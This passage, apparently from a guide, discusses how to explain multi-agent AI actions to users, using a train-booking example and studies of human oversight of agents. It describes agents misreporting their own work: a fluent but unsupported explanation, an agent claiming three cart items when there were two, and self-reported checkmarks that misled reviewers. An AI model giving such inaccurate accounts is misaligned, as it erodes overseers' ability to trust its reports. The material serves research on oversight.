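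They tested these explanations on 90 people in three game scenarios. In two scenarios, participants predicted what the agent would do next. In the third, they worked with the agent and chose their own next action. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanation | Explanation with a future action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack an enemy base | 38% | 50% or 53% (the paper gives both) | 60% |
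| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Explanations with a future action did better than no explanation in all three scenarios. They clearly beat ordinary causal explanations only in the shared task, where they also got the top rating for completeness about twice as often (40% against 20%). Madumal and colleagues say they don't yet know why the shared task was different. One likely reason is that a partner who knows what the agent plans to do next can prepare for it, while an observer has less use for the information.

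This suggests that explanations people read during a run should include what the agent plans to do next. If the assistant paused after E3 to say that it would now exclude trains arriving after 10:00, the traveller could correct the deadline before losing the £45 train. After the purchase, the traveller could only use the same information to understand why they lost it.

The "A enables B, B causes C" form doesn't determine which chain to describe, though. "The budget check enabled the purchase, which cost you £140" fits the form and is true, but it doesn't explain why the fare was so high. The software also relied on causal graphs that the researchers drew by hand for games with four or five possible actions. They acknowledge that drawing graphs by hand may be impractical in larger domains.

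### Which link people pick as the cause

Researchers have found some patterns in which link people choose when they explain the outcome of a chain.

In Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, people who read about chains of physical events tended to pick the more recent cause. But if the chain began with a human action, they traced the outcome back through the physical events to the person. Their judgements of whether a cause was enough to produce the outcome matched their choices better than their judgements of how closely the cause and outcome went together.

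A person in the middle of a causal chain can change which cause people accept as the explanation. In *Mediators or Alternative Explanations*, Nagel and Stephan (2015) showed 139 people the gym grades of a small class in which one sex did better. Participants first rated how appropriate it was to call gender crucial to the grades. Some then learned that the better-performing sex was more muscular or agile, and they still considered gender crucial. Others learned that the teacher liked that sex more and graded accordingly. Their ratings for gender fell, and they treated the teacher's preference as the explanation instead, although they understood that it depended on gender.

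A second experiment, with 201 people, tested whether any deliberate action has this effect. In the story, a warning light on a funfair ride came on for heavy passengers, who then had to get off. The explanations for the light included an automatic scale and an operator protecting passengers. Nagel and Stephan conclude that a deliberate action replaces the original cause only when it breaks a norm, as the teacher's unfair grading did.

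Memory also seems to affect whether people accept that the first step in a chain caused the last. Nagel and Stephan describe a study by Johnson and Ahn in which people were more likely to accept this if they remembered the chain as a single unit. They readily agreed that exercise caused someone to drink a bottle of water, by making them thirsty. They were much less willing to agree that spicy food caused someone to urinate, even though they accepted that the food made the person drink and that drinking made the person urinate. Few travellers will remember "host's message, arrival deadline, excluded train" as a unit, so the explanation probably has to state the links between the message and the price.

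None of these experiments involved software agents, so applying them to the ticket is partly guesswork. If the traveller sees the calendar agent as a mechanism, they may trace the price through it to the last human action and blame the host, but if they think the agent made a bad decision, they may blame the agent instead. The wording could affect which one they blame. "Your host's message ruled out the £45 train" points to the host, while "The calendar agent treated your host's message about coffee as a deadline" points to the agent's misreading. The second is better because it includes the step that turned a friendly remark into a rule.

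### Choosing links that are true, sufficient and few

A good explanation of a chain of steps must be true, both in each step and as a whole. It must include enough steps to show the reader how they produced the outcome, but not too many to read.

| Explanation of the £140 price | True? | Sufficient? | Few? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty price feed led to your ticket (in the run with the backup) | No | No | Yes |
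| The assistant took 10:00 as your deadline, which ruled out the £45 train | Yes | No, because the £95 train also arrives by 10:00 | Yes |
| The assistant took 10:00 as your deadline from a message about coffee, which ruled out the £45 train, and your departure rule ruled out the £95 train | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All seven events, with their inputs and results | Yes | Yes | No |

The second row is still the best answer for someone who asks only about the £45 train. It is incomplete for someone who asks why the price was £140, because the departure rule also contributed to the price but did not result from the note. Software that starts at the note and follows its effects forward would never reach E5.

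A person can write the third row by hand because the ticket run has only seven events. For a longer run, software could test whether a set of links is sufficient by holding those links fixed, letting everything else vary, and checking whether the outcome still occurs. It could test single links first, then pairs and triples. A run of 59 actions has 34,279 sets of one, two or three actions, so testing each set 100 times would take more than three million re-runs. Some outcomes will also need more than three links.

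Shortening an explanation can make it less accurate. Gajcin and Dusparic describe work in which researchers trained a decision tree to imitate an agent playing a Mario game. Shallower trees had shorter paths to each decision, which were easier to follow, but they imitated the agent less well and scored lower in the game.

No method covered here reliably finds links that meet all three requirements in a long run with many agents. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published an investigation that involved about 1,200 agents. That many agents form about 720,000 pairs, and any pair might contain a link that the explanation needs.

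## Writing a reason card

A reason card sets out the links that matter so that the traveller can use them. It always gives the outcome first, then one to three causes, then one change that would have altered the outcome, and finally what remains unknown. This card is for a traveller who asks why the ticket cost £140.

| Part | What the traveller reads | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | You asked for the cheapest train in time for Thursday's meeting. The assistant bought the 07:05, which arrives at 09:35, for £140. | E1, E7 |
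| Cause | The assistant took 10:00 as your arrival time from your host's message about coffee. This ruled out the £45 train, which arrives at 10:40. | E3, E4 |
| Cause | Your saved rule against leaving before 06:30 ruled out the £95 train, which leaves at 06:10. | E5 |
| What would have changed it | With an 11:00 arrival time, the assistant would probably have bought the £45 ticket. | Re-runs |
| Not known | The assistant didn't ask whether you wanted to be there for coffee. If you didn't, tell it to use the meeting's start time. It found three trains, and the log doesn't show whether there were others. | No log entry |

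The line about change assumes that someone has re-run the booking with an 11:00 deadline and that nearly all the re-runs ended with the £45 ticket. On a screen, each event number would open its log entry, where readers could find more detail.

### The outcome

The outcome line gives the train, the times and the price, which the traveller can check against the ticket. The causes listed below it depend on its wording. If a traveller asks only about the £45 train, the outcome line should be "The assistant did not book the £45 train", and the arrival time is the only cause the card needs.

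The card repeats the traveller's request because people forget exactly what they asked for. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends that screens on which people approve an agent's next action show the user's original instruction word for word and take the details of the action from the log instead of the agent's paraphrase. On the ticket card, "in time for Thursday's meeting" appears just above a cause about coffee, so the traveller can spot the mismatch.

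### Choosing the causes

A writer can pick the causes that mattered most or the ones the reader can act on. In the ticket run, both approaches lead to the 10:00 deadline, which added the most to the price and which the traveller can correct. They would have conflicted if engineering works had also cancelled a £30 train that met both conditions. The cancellation would have cost the traveller more than the deadline did, and the traveller could have done nothing about it. A card that listed only causes the traveller could change would leave out the cancellation and make the whole price look like the result of a setting. It seems better to choose causes by how much they mattered, and to put what the reader can do in the line about change.

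The ticket card needs two causes. According to US guidance for lenders, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so a maximum of three is slightly stricter.

The writer also has to choose whether to explain a step by its reasons or its mechanics. "The assistant took 10:00 as your arrival time" gives a reason, while "the model returned 10:00 and the software stored it in the plan" describes the mechanics. Reasons suit steps in which an agent applied a goal, a belief or a rule, and mechanics suit other steps.

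In the driving study by Gyevnar and colleagues, 73% of the explanations combined at least two kinds of content, such as a purpose and a mechanical cause. But a purpose is worth including only if it is specific. For the car that turned right and stopped for pedestrians, raters gave 4.8 out of 5 to an explanation that it was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe, but only 2.06 to "It just followed the directions."

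### Linking each cause to its log entry

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, describe software that finds the log entry behind a cause automatically. It works for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. In their main example, a household robot orders beer online, and someone asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. The software takes four steps:

1. It finds the plan that the robot was following when it placed the order.
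2. It finds the plan that would have fetched a beer from the fridge.
3. It lists the conditions that the fridge plan needed and the ordering plan did not. The only one is that there is beer in the fridge.
4. It searches the log backwards for the latest event that made this condition false, which is the robot noticing that the fridge had no beer.

For the £45 train, the unmet condition is arrival by the deadline. The train's arrival time never changed, so the condition became false at E3, when the deadline moved from 11:00 to 10:00. E4 only applied the new deadline, so a card that linked to E4 alone would show the traveller the rejection but not the change that caused it.

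In another example, a cleaning robot skips a crowded dining room. The software returns two events, a notice of heavy foot traffic and the resulting change in which room the robot cleans next. Listing them separately on a card would count one cause twice, which is why E3 and E4 share a line on the ticket card.

The method assumes that something blocked the alternative. If the agent could have taken either option, the log also has to record why it chose the one it did, and many logs don't. Davies and Esfandiari tried the software on three small programs and did not test it on readers.

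Mauri and Minor, in *Towards Explainable BDI Agents for End-users*, instead have builders list the possible answers in advance. Their agents are simulated electric trikes that carry passengers, and one question people wanted to ask was "Why is my trike late?" Possible answers include that an earlier passenger's trip or a charging trip overran. The software tests each answer against the log. To test whether an earlier passenger's trip caused the delay, it checks whether the latest expected end of that trip falls after the start of the current one. A language model then uses everyday words to express whichever answer passes.

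This approach would suit a booking assistant, since a train can be ruled out for only a limited number of reasons. It keeps the language model from choosing the cause, the step where fluent but false explanations usually begin. But the software can never give an answer that isn't on the list. For instance, the list leaves out traffic jams because the simulation ignores them. On a real road, a passenger held up by one would get no answer or a wrong one. Mauri and Minor also don't say what to do when several answers pass the test, as two would for the £140 price. They had not yet evaluated the design with users.

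### What a contrast removes

If the reader's question names an alternative, the card can be much shorter. Winikoff uses the alternative to filter the full list of reasons. The software drops any goal that both options would have served. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that the reader found nothing odd about them. It includes the agent's choices only from the point where the two options diverge.

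The coffee-fetching agent had six reasons for getting its own staff card. If someone asks why it didn't get a colleague's card, the software keeps only two of them, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The software drops Ann's absence because it explains why the agent went to the kitchen, not whose card it took. If the question names no alternative, the software keeps every reason that is relevant to at least one possible alternative.

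Winikoff compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated goal-plan trees. Once the full explanation had more than about 10 reasons, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly the same however long the full one grew. For a long run, using a contrastive explanation shortens the text more than any editing of sentences could.

Winikoff then tested whether people prefer the shorter version. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenes for each. Some saw full explanations, some saw contrastive ones and some saw none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for every scene. Winikoff excluded careless and inconsistent responses, which left 104 of 161 people. The table's counts of reasons come from the wording that participants read.

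| What the machine did | Reasons, full → contrastive | Contrastive explanation | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 → 1 | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixed by hand | 3 → 1 | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flipped a pancake with a spatula | 4 → 1 | It has a spatula | Full |
| Drone moved towards a charging station | 4 → 1 | It was not at the charging station | Full |
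| Drone handed over supplies | 7 → 3 | It was with the responder, had the supplies and had not delivered them | No clear preference |
| Drone moved towards the depot | 7 → 2 | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | Opinions split |

According to Winikoff, the software used the wrong alternative in the spatula scene. It contrasted the spatula with tossing the pancake in the air, so it left out the fact that the first side was cooked. The software seems to have made the same mistake in the charging scene. It explained why the drone didn't start charging at once and left out the low battery, which is probably what most people wanted to hear about. A contrastive explanation therefore depends on guessing correctly what the reader expected, and a wrong guess on the ticket card could remove the one cause the traveller needs.

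People who saw contrastive explanations trusted both machines about half a point more, on a five-point scale, than people who saw full ones. They did not rate the explanations as better, or the level of detail as closer to right. In the spatula and charging scenes, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put readers off. The machines had behaved sensibly in these scenes, so the drop in confidence was undesirable, but a traveller with a £140 ticket has good reason to lose some confidence.

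### The change that would have altered the outcome

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, developed a method for choosing this line in smart homes and offices, where fixed rules control the devices. The software generally discards changes that nobody can make, such as better weather. It then ranks the others on four measures: how many things would have to be different, how long ago they were last in that state, how much else in the building would change as a result, and how unusual the situation was. It never suggests more than three changes at once.

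These measures also apply to the ticket. Setting the arrival time to 11:00 and deleting the departure rule are each a single change within the traveller's control. But deleting the rule would have saved less and would affect every later trip, while changing the arrival time affects only one booking.

The method can still produce bad advice. In an example by Trapp and colleagues, Alice walks into her living room wanting it dark and finds the lamp on. The software's explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. This doesn't help someone who wants to sit there in the dark, and it also seems to be false. Two rules were keeping the lamp on, one for the time of day and one for sunset. Whether high or low numbers take priority in the paper's scale, one of these rules outranks the rule that turns the lamp off in an empty room. A re-run with the room empty would have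 caught the error, so the change line on a card needs to be checked with a re-run too.

Trapp and colleagues also asked 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, to rank causal and counterfactual explanations in six confusing scenes. Neither type ranked higher overall. People tended to prefer the causal explanation when they were short of time, and the counterfactual when they wanted to fix something and could make the suggested change. On a five-point scale, they rated the causal wording much clearer (4.24 against 2.94) but rated the content of the two about equally (3.53 against 3.65).

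Some of the difficulty came from the software's rigid template, which produced explanations such as that a locked door would be open if the time were not earlier than 8:30. But people write complicated counterfactuals too. In Gyevnar and colleagues' study, counterfactual explanations averaged about 25 words and had the most complex grammar of the three kinds that people rated. The ticket card therefore gives the causes first, in plain sentences, and includes only one short counterfactual.

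A counterfactual may also fail to help the reader act. *ACTER* (2024) describes a method that explains an agent's failure by showing how different earlier actions would have avoided it. Non-experts rated these explanations higher on every measure of quality, but were no better at diagnosing and correcting failures with them. One possible reason is that a reader can know what would have been different without knowing what to do. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) draws this distinction between counterfactual explanations and directive ones, which recommend an action.

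"With an 11:00 arrival time" is a counterfactual, and "tell it to use the meeting's start time" is a directive. The directive is good advice only for a traveller who doesn't want the coffee, so the card includes that condition.

### Marking what remains unknown

Hossain and colleagues recommend that a screen show where evidence is missing. Their software labels actions that break the user's instructions separately from actions it lacks the evidence to judge, so missing evidence counts neither as a fault nor as a clean result. A card can likewise name each gap in the evidence. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" would apply to every card and give the traveller nothing to check.

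The right wording depends on why the information is missing.

| Why it is missing | Wording for the ticket |
|---|---|
| Nobody recorded it | The log doesn't show whether there were other trains |
| Only the agent's own note supports it | The calendar agent's note gives coffee as the reason for the 10:00 deadline |
| Nobody has tested it | The assistant might have bought the £45 ticket with an 11:00 arrival time |
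| Only the reader knows | The assistant didn't ask whether you wanted to be there for coffee |

If the source of the 10:00 deadline were missing from the log, the card should still give the first cause, followed by "The log doesn't show where this time came from." Without that sentence, the traveller would probably assume somebody had set the deadline on purpose.

A reason card doesn't need to list everything that is unknown about what the agent did. Nobody knows why the language model treated a remark about coffee as a deadline, but knowing wouldn't change what the traveller does next. The answer to the question about other trains might, because the traveller can search for them.

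### Three bad cards

These cards answer the same question about the £140 ticket.

| Type of card | What the traveller reads | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| True but irrelevant | Your ticket cost £140. This was within your £150 limit, so the budget agent passed it (E6). With a £130 limit, the assistant would not have bought this ticket. | The budget check ruled out no trains. A lower limit would have meant no ticket, not a cheaper one. |
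| Fluent but unsupported | Your ticket cost £140. The assistant compared every train and chose the best balance of price and comfort (E4, E5). Booking a week earlier would have saved you money. | E4 and E5 record a deadline and a departure rule, and nothing about comfort. Nobody tested an earlier booking. |
| Complete but unreadable | E1 request. E2 start = 11:00. E3 arrive_by = 10:00, to plan. E4 3 trains → 2. E5 min_dep = 06:30, 2 → 1. E6 140 ≤ 150, pass. E7 paid. Price depends on E1, E3, E4, E5, E7. | The traveller has to work out what each entry means and never learns that the deadline came from a message about coffee. |

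The but-for test would catch the irrelevant card, because the price stays the same without the budget check. Checking every claim against the log would not catch it, since all the card's claims are correct.

The unsupported card is probably the most dangerous. Its event numbers make it look as well sourced as the good card, and a traveller who doesn't open them won't see that they don't support it. Software can easily check that E4 exists, but a person or a reliable program also has to check that E4 supports the sentence.

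The unreadable card would pass both checks. Asking people to rate it might not expose the problem either, because raters tend to prefer longer explanations. Longer explanations scored higher in Gyevnar and colleagues' study, although it compared ordinary sentences, not log entries.

### The same facts as a log and as linked consequences

Replacing a correct log with a card takes effort, so it matters whether the card helps readers do better. Hossain and colleagues tested a similar change with people who had to approve or refuse an agent's next action.

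In their main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and then asks for permission to send it. The request looks fine because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. The reader can see the problem only by connecting the file's contents with the user's instruction. Similarly, in the ticket purchase, nothing at E7 looks wrong to someone who hasn't seen E3.

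The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces:

- The basic prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The exact-action prompt added the details, such as the file and the recipient.
- The chronological log added the user's original instruction and every earlier event in time order.
- The linked version contained exactly the same facts as the log. It put the instruction at the top, highlighted the events that mattered and joined them to the pending action in a short statement. For the invoices, the statement explained that the attachment came from raw rows and that sending it would pass it to the auditor.

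The linked version never labelled an action as forbidden, so readers still had to compare it with the instruction themselves.

After two practice rounds, each person made 12 decisions about email and calendars, shared documents or purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's instruction and half were legitimate. People made 960 decisions in total, 120 on each kind of request per interface.

| Interface | Wrongly approved | Rightly approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
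|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Linked consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Wrong approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the basic prompt and the log. They fell by another 8.3 points with the linked version, and only this second drop can be due to how the facts were organised.

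Even that difference may be due to chance. After adjusting for task type, run length, decision order and differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the linked version reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. That interval includes no effect, as do the intervals for comprehension and right approvals. The evidence for a time saving is a little stronger (5.4 seconds, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0), but it applies only to this set of scenarios.

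People could also reduce wrong approvals by refusing everything. Right approvals fell slightly with each richer interface, so people may have become a little more inclined to refuse. Overall, people using the linked version made 194 correct decisions out of 240, against 186 with the log, and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better.

People wrongly approved fewer requests with the linked version than with the log, both when the fault was visible in the action itself (7 out of 40, against 10) and when it depended on earlier events (22 out of 80, against 29). In the 12-step runs, the counts were 13 and 20 out of 60. But when the fault hinged on a dependency that ran across several steps, people wrongly approved 7 of 30 requests with either interface. That is about the usual rate for the linked version and lower than usual for the log, but it means the linked version had no advantage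 in the cases where readers should have needed it most. The groups are small and overlap, so this result is a reason for caution rather than firm evidence.

The study is stronger evidence for giving readers the facts than for any particular layout. Its participants made decisions about a pending action and had a clear instruction to compare it against, while the traveller reads the card after paying. Every linked statement they saw was meant to be correct. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people notice a wrong one, and they call for a study of this because a confident summary gives readers a new thing to trust. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and half of the requests broke the rules, far more than anyone would meet in everyday use.

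### Words or a diagram

Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may compress a long dependency too much, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step account might work better. Lee and colleagues' deck of design cards offers seven forms, including lists, plain language, metaphors and diagrams.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for diagrams in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They gave 125 people step-by-step solutions to school maths problems, most with an error planted in one step. Each person checked ten solutions in one of four formats and had to find the faulty step.

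| Format | Errors detected | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | about 60 s |
| Interactive code-like steps | 82.5% | about 60 s |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 57.9 s |

The diagram did best, but interactive text provided more than half of the same advantage over plain text. The interactive text used the same colour for the same quantity throughout, kept a summary of the problem in view and showed one step at a time. A builder could add these features to a card without drawing a diagram. The results may not carry over to a chain of agents' decisions, because the solutions had only four to seven steps of arithmetic, and a reader can recalculate each number.

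For the ticket, the two causes fit in two sentences, so a diagram would add little. It would help more if the 10:00 deadline had passed through several agents and files before it reached the search, because the reader could follow it from one box to the next. But an arrow can mislead in the same way as "led to". In the run with the broken price feed, arrows from the fault to the backup and then to the purchase would wrongly suggest that the fault caused the purchase. Before drawing a chain of arrows, the writer should check that changing what the first box describes would have changed what the last one describes.

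## Limiting how much the reader is shown

A traveller who books two trips a week would get about a hundred reason cards a year. Even if every card were short and accurate, the traveller might stop reading them within a month. An explanation can burden its reader in four ways, and reducing one burden can increase another.

Length is the most obvious thing to limit, because people tend to skim long material. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 researchers how they usually review the work of AI agents. Thirteen said they skimmed and picked out whatever seemed important, and only two said they read the outputs from beginning to end.

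A short text can still be hard to understand if the reader has to link several ideas. People may then settle on one idea and ignore the rest. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) describes a participant who was shown an explanation that combined several features of a song, but who concluded that the computer had recommended it because of its loudness.

Even brief interruptions add up, and people start to resent them or agree without reading. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. One expected to react to prominent suggestions with "don't tell me what to do". In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn that constant requests for approval can tire people and make their consent superficial.

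A reader who understands an explanation still has to check whether it is true. When that takes a lot of effort, people check something easier or nothing at all. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they settled for efficient oversight, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. One of Pu and colleagues' interviewees, who had no technical background, couldn't judge what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it."

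Cutting words therefore isn't enough. The unreadable card for the ticket was only about 40 words long, and "I bought the cheapest suitable train" is easy to read but very hard to check.

### The whole truth, without overwhelming anyone

The best-known advice on this comes from Todd Kulesza and others, who studied how people without training understand software that learns. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, list it as four principles:

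- Be iterative: let people build up their understanding over repeated use.
- Be sound: say only what is true of the system.
- Be complete: cover everything that affects the result.
- Don't overwhelm: keep the explanation within what people can take in.

Making an explanation complete conflicts with keeping it readable. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a model that uses 10,000 features. Explaining only the ten most important features for each prediction makes the explanation readable but incomplete.

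The 2013 experiment compared different compromises. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to songs that a program had chosen for them and read explanations on paper. The explanations varied in how much of the process they covered, and some described a simplified stand-in instead of the program's real method. After each song, a researcher asked why the program had recommended it. The researchers scored each person's understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones.

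| Explanation | Understanding | Trust and effort |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | Three of the four highest scores | Most trusted it |
| Simplified but complete | Second-highest average | The three lowest trust scores, but people thought it most worth the effort |
| Accurate but incomplete | Among the lowest | More trust, but people saw less benefit for the effort |
| Medium on both | Mostly low | People saw less benefit for the effort |

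Kulesza and colleagues expected the medium version to be the best compromise and the fullest one to overload people, but they concluded that completeness matters more than soundness. This counts against shortening explanations, but each version had only four or five readers. Those readers also sat with a researcher for up to two hours and had to discuss every song. A traveller glancing at a phone has far less time and no one asking questions.

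A complete explanation also didn't convince people that it was complete. At some point, every participant assumed that the program used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though one of the sheets listed everything the program could use.

In the larger 2015 experiment, Kulesza and colleagues asked 77 people with little or no programming experience to improve a program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball. For 40 of them, the program showed which words it relied on and let them add, remove or adjust those words. The other 37 could only correct its labels. After 30 minutes, the first group scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked, with no measurable increase in reported workload. The 52% probably overstates the benefit, because only the first group could see a display of important words during the test, similar to the one they had used.

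The researchers avoided overload partly by simplifying the program instead of its explanation. The program started with only ten words, because their tests had shown no improvement from using up to 50. But once people had labelled many messages, using so few words made it less accurate. When the researchers later recalculated the second group's results using every word, the average accuracy score rose from 0.77 to 0.94. Similarly, the builder of a booking assistant could shorten every explanation by letting fewer agents rule out trains, but the bookings might be worse.

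Anderson and colleagues took these principles to an agent that plays a simple strategy game. They worked with 124 people who had no training in AI, and used two kinds of explanation. A heat map showed which parts of the game the agent was paying attention to. A set of bars showed what it expected to gain or lose from each possible action, split by type:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects after taking action a in situation s, and each Q_c counts only one type of reward, such as damage to enemies or damage to allies. One group saw only the map, one saw only the bars, one saw both and one saw neither.

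Only the people who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent worked than those who saw neither. But they reported a disproportionately high mental load, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group.

Some effort is still useful. Anderson and colleagues distinguish the effort of solving the problem itself, learning from the explanation, and doing things that don't help, such as hunting for the relevant part. A good explanation reduces this last kind. For the traveller, working out whether coffee was a firm appointment is useful effort, while finding E3 among the other entries is wasted.

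### What slows readers down most

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much different kinds of complexity make explanations harder to use. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take very long breaks. Participants read rules that a program supposedly used to recommend meals or medicines to aliens, a topic nobody had prior knowledge of. They then predicted a recommendation, checked one, or worked out whether one would still be right if a single fact changed.

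The table gives the estimated extra time per question. The ranges cover the meal and medicine versions.

| Addition to the explanation | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each line's result | 1.6–2.4 seconds |
| One more concept to learn | 5.9–6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9–1.9 seconds, possibly due to chance |

A new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept separately and then referred to it by name than when they spelled it out where it applied. The researchers had expected separate definitions to be faster.

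"Shared plan", "preference agent" and "arrival constraint" would each be a new concept to someone reading a ticket card. A writer can avoid all three with "your rule against leaving before 06:30", which also puts the rule where the reader needs it. Repeating "10:00" in two sentences probably adds very little reading effort, so there is little reason to replace it with "the aforementioned constraint".

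Participants took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer what-if questions than to make predictions, and they made more errors. But they had to work out the answers themselves, while a reason card gives the answer. The result is therefore a better argument for stating what an 11:00 deadline would have changed than for leaving it out.

Extra complexity had no clear effect on accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy before speed. They also excluded more than half of their recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions. A traveller without such instructions, who might also have failed the practice questions, may give up on a complicated explanation. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) found the same pattern of slower answers with little effect on accuracy, but it is an earlier version of the same work, not an independent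 replication.

There is better evidence that complexity can harm decisions. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, gave people diagrams of causes and effects for everyday decisions about health, money and other topics. Some saw a complex diagram of the whole subject, and others a simple one with only the causes relevant to the choice. In one experiment, people made the right choice 57% of the time with no diagram, 68% with a simple one and 59% with a complex one. These figures are averages of the paper's results for 12 topics.

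Complex diagrams were worse than no diagram for five topics, including choosing a college, where accuracy fell from 44% to 28%. Simple diagrams did slightly worse than no diagram for buying a house and for two questions about saving, perhaps because people already had useful knowledge. Another experiment in *Less is more* shows a similar overall pattern, with averages of 60%, 75% and 62% over ten of the topics.

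*It's Complicated*, by the same pair of researchers, had found an advantage for tailored diagrams two years earlier. In both papers, keeping the complex diagram and highlighting the relevant path also improved decisions. A builder may therefore not have to delete detail, as long as the reader can see at once which part answers the question. Neither paper involved agents.

These results can be reconciled with the music study because the participants had different tasks. The people learning about music recommendations needed to understand a whole system, while Kleinberg and Marsh's participants had to make one choice. A traveller asking about one ticket is more like the second group.

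### Looking for errors in a finished run

The most direct evidence about agents comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser to carry out tasks. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and 8 of those in the second study had also taken part in the first. Someone with no experience of agents would probably find the checking harder.

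In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could follow its work in a long list of steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In the most common error, which happened six times, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

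More detail wouldn't always have helped. When one participant ordered a pizza with two extras, the agent wrote that there were three items in the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the browser showed only two.

The second study replaced the long list with three shorter designs, though the full record remained available. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" design described the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A "specification" design listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

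| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People who missed an error often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows that the agent visited sensible places in a sensible order, but not whether it read the right number there. A flowchart of the ticket run would look just as sensible: read the calendar, search for trains, apply preferences, check the budget, buy.

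The differences between the designs are only suggestive. The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 wrong answers caught out of 23, and people used each design on different tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. The specification also took the longest. Some people found it disconnected from what the agent had done, and they went back to the full record more often than with the other designs.

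For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited 12 new people and built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant step. Everyone checked four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original. People who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one, though the difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one.

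That small gain came entirely from people accepting two more right answers with the new interface. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface.

People were, however, more confident in the wrong answers they accepted when they used the new interface, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. Overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, is worse when people are confident because they have less reason to look again. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements raised people's confidence. They had added the ticks by hand according to the agent's own account, so readers also saw a tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met.

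The agent ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to spot, and people who rarely find an error may stop looking.

### Putting detail in layers

A common remedy is to start with very little and let readers open more. The ticket explanation could have three layers.

| Layer | What the traveller sees |
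|---|---|
| Always visible | I bought the 07:05 train for £140. I took 10:00 as your arrival time because of your host's message about coffee. |
| After one tap | The reason card |
| After another tap | The log entries behind each cause, with the host's exact words |

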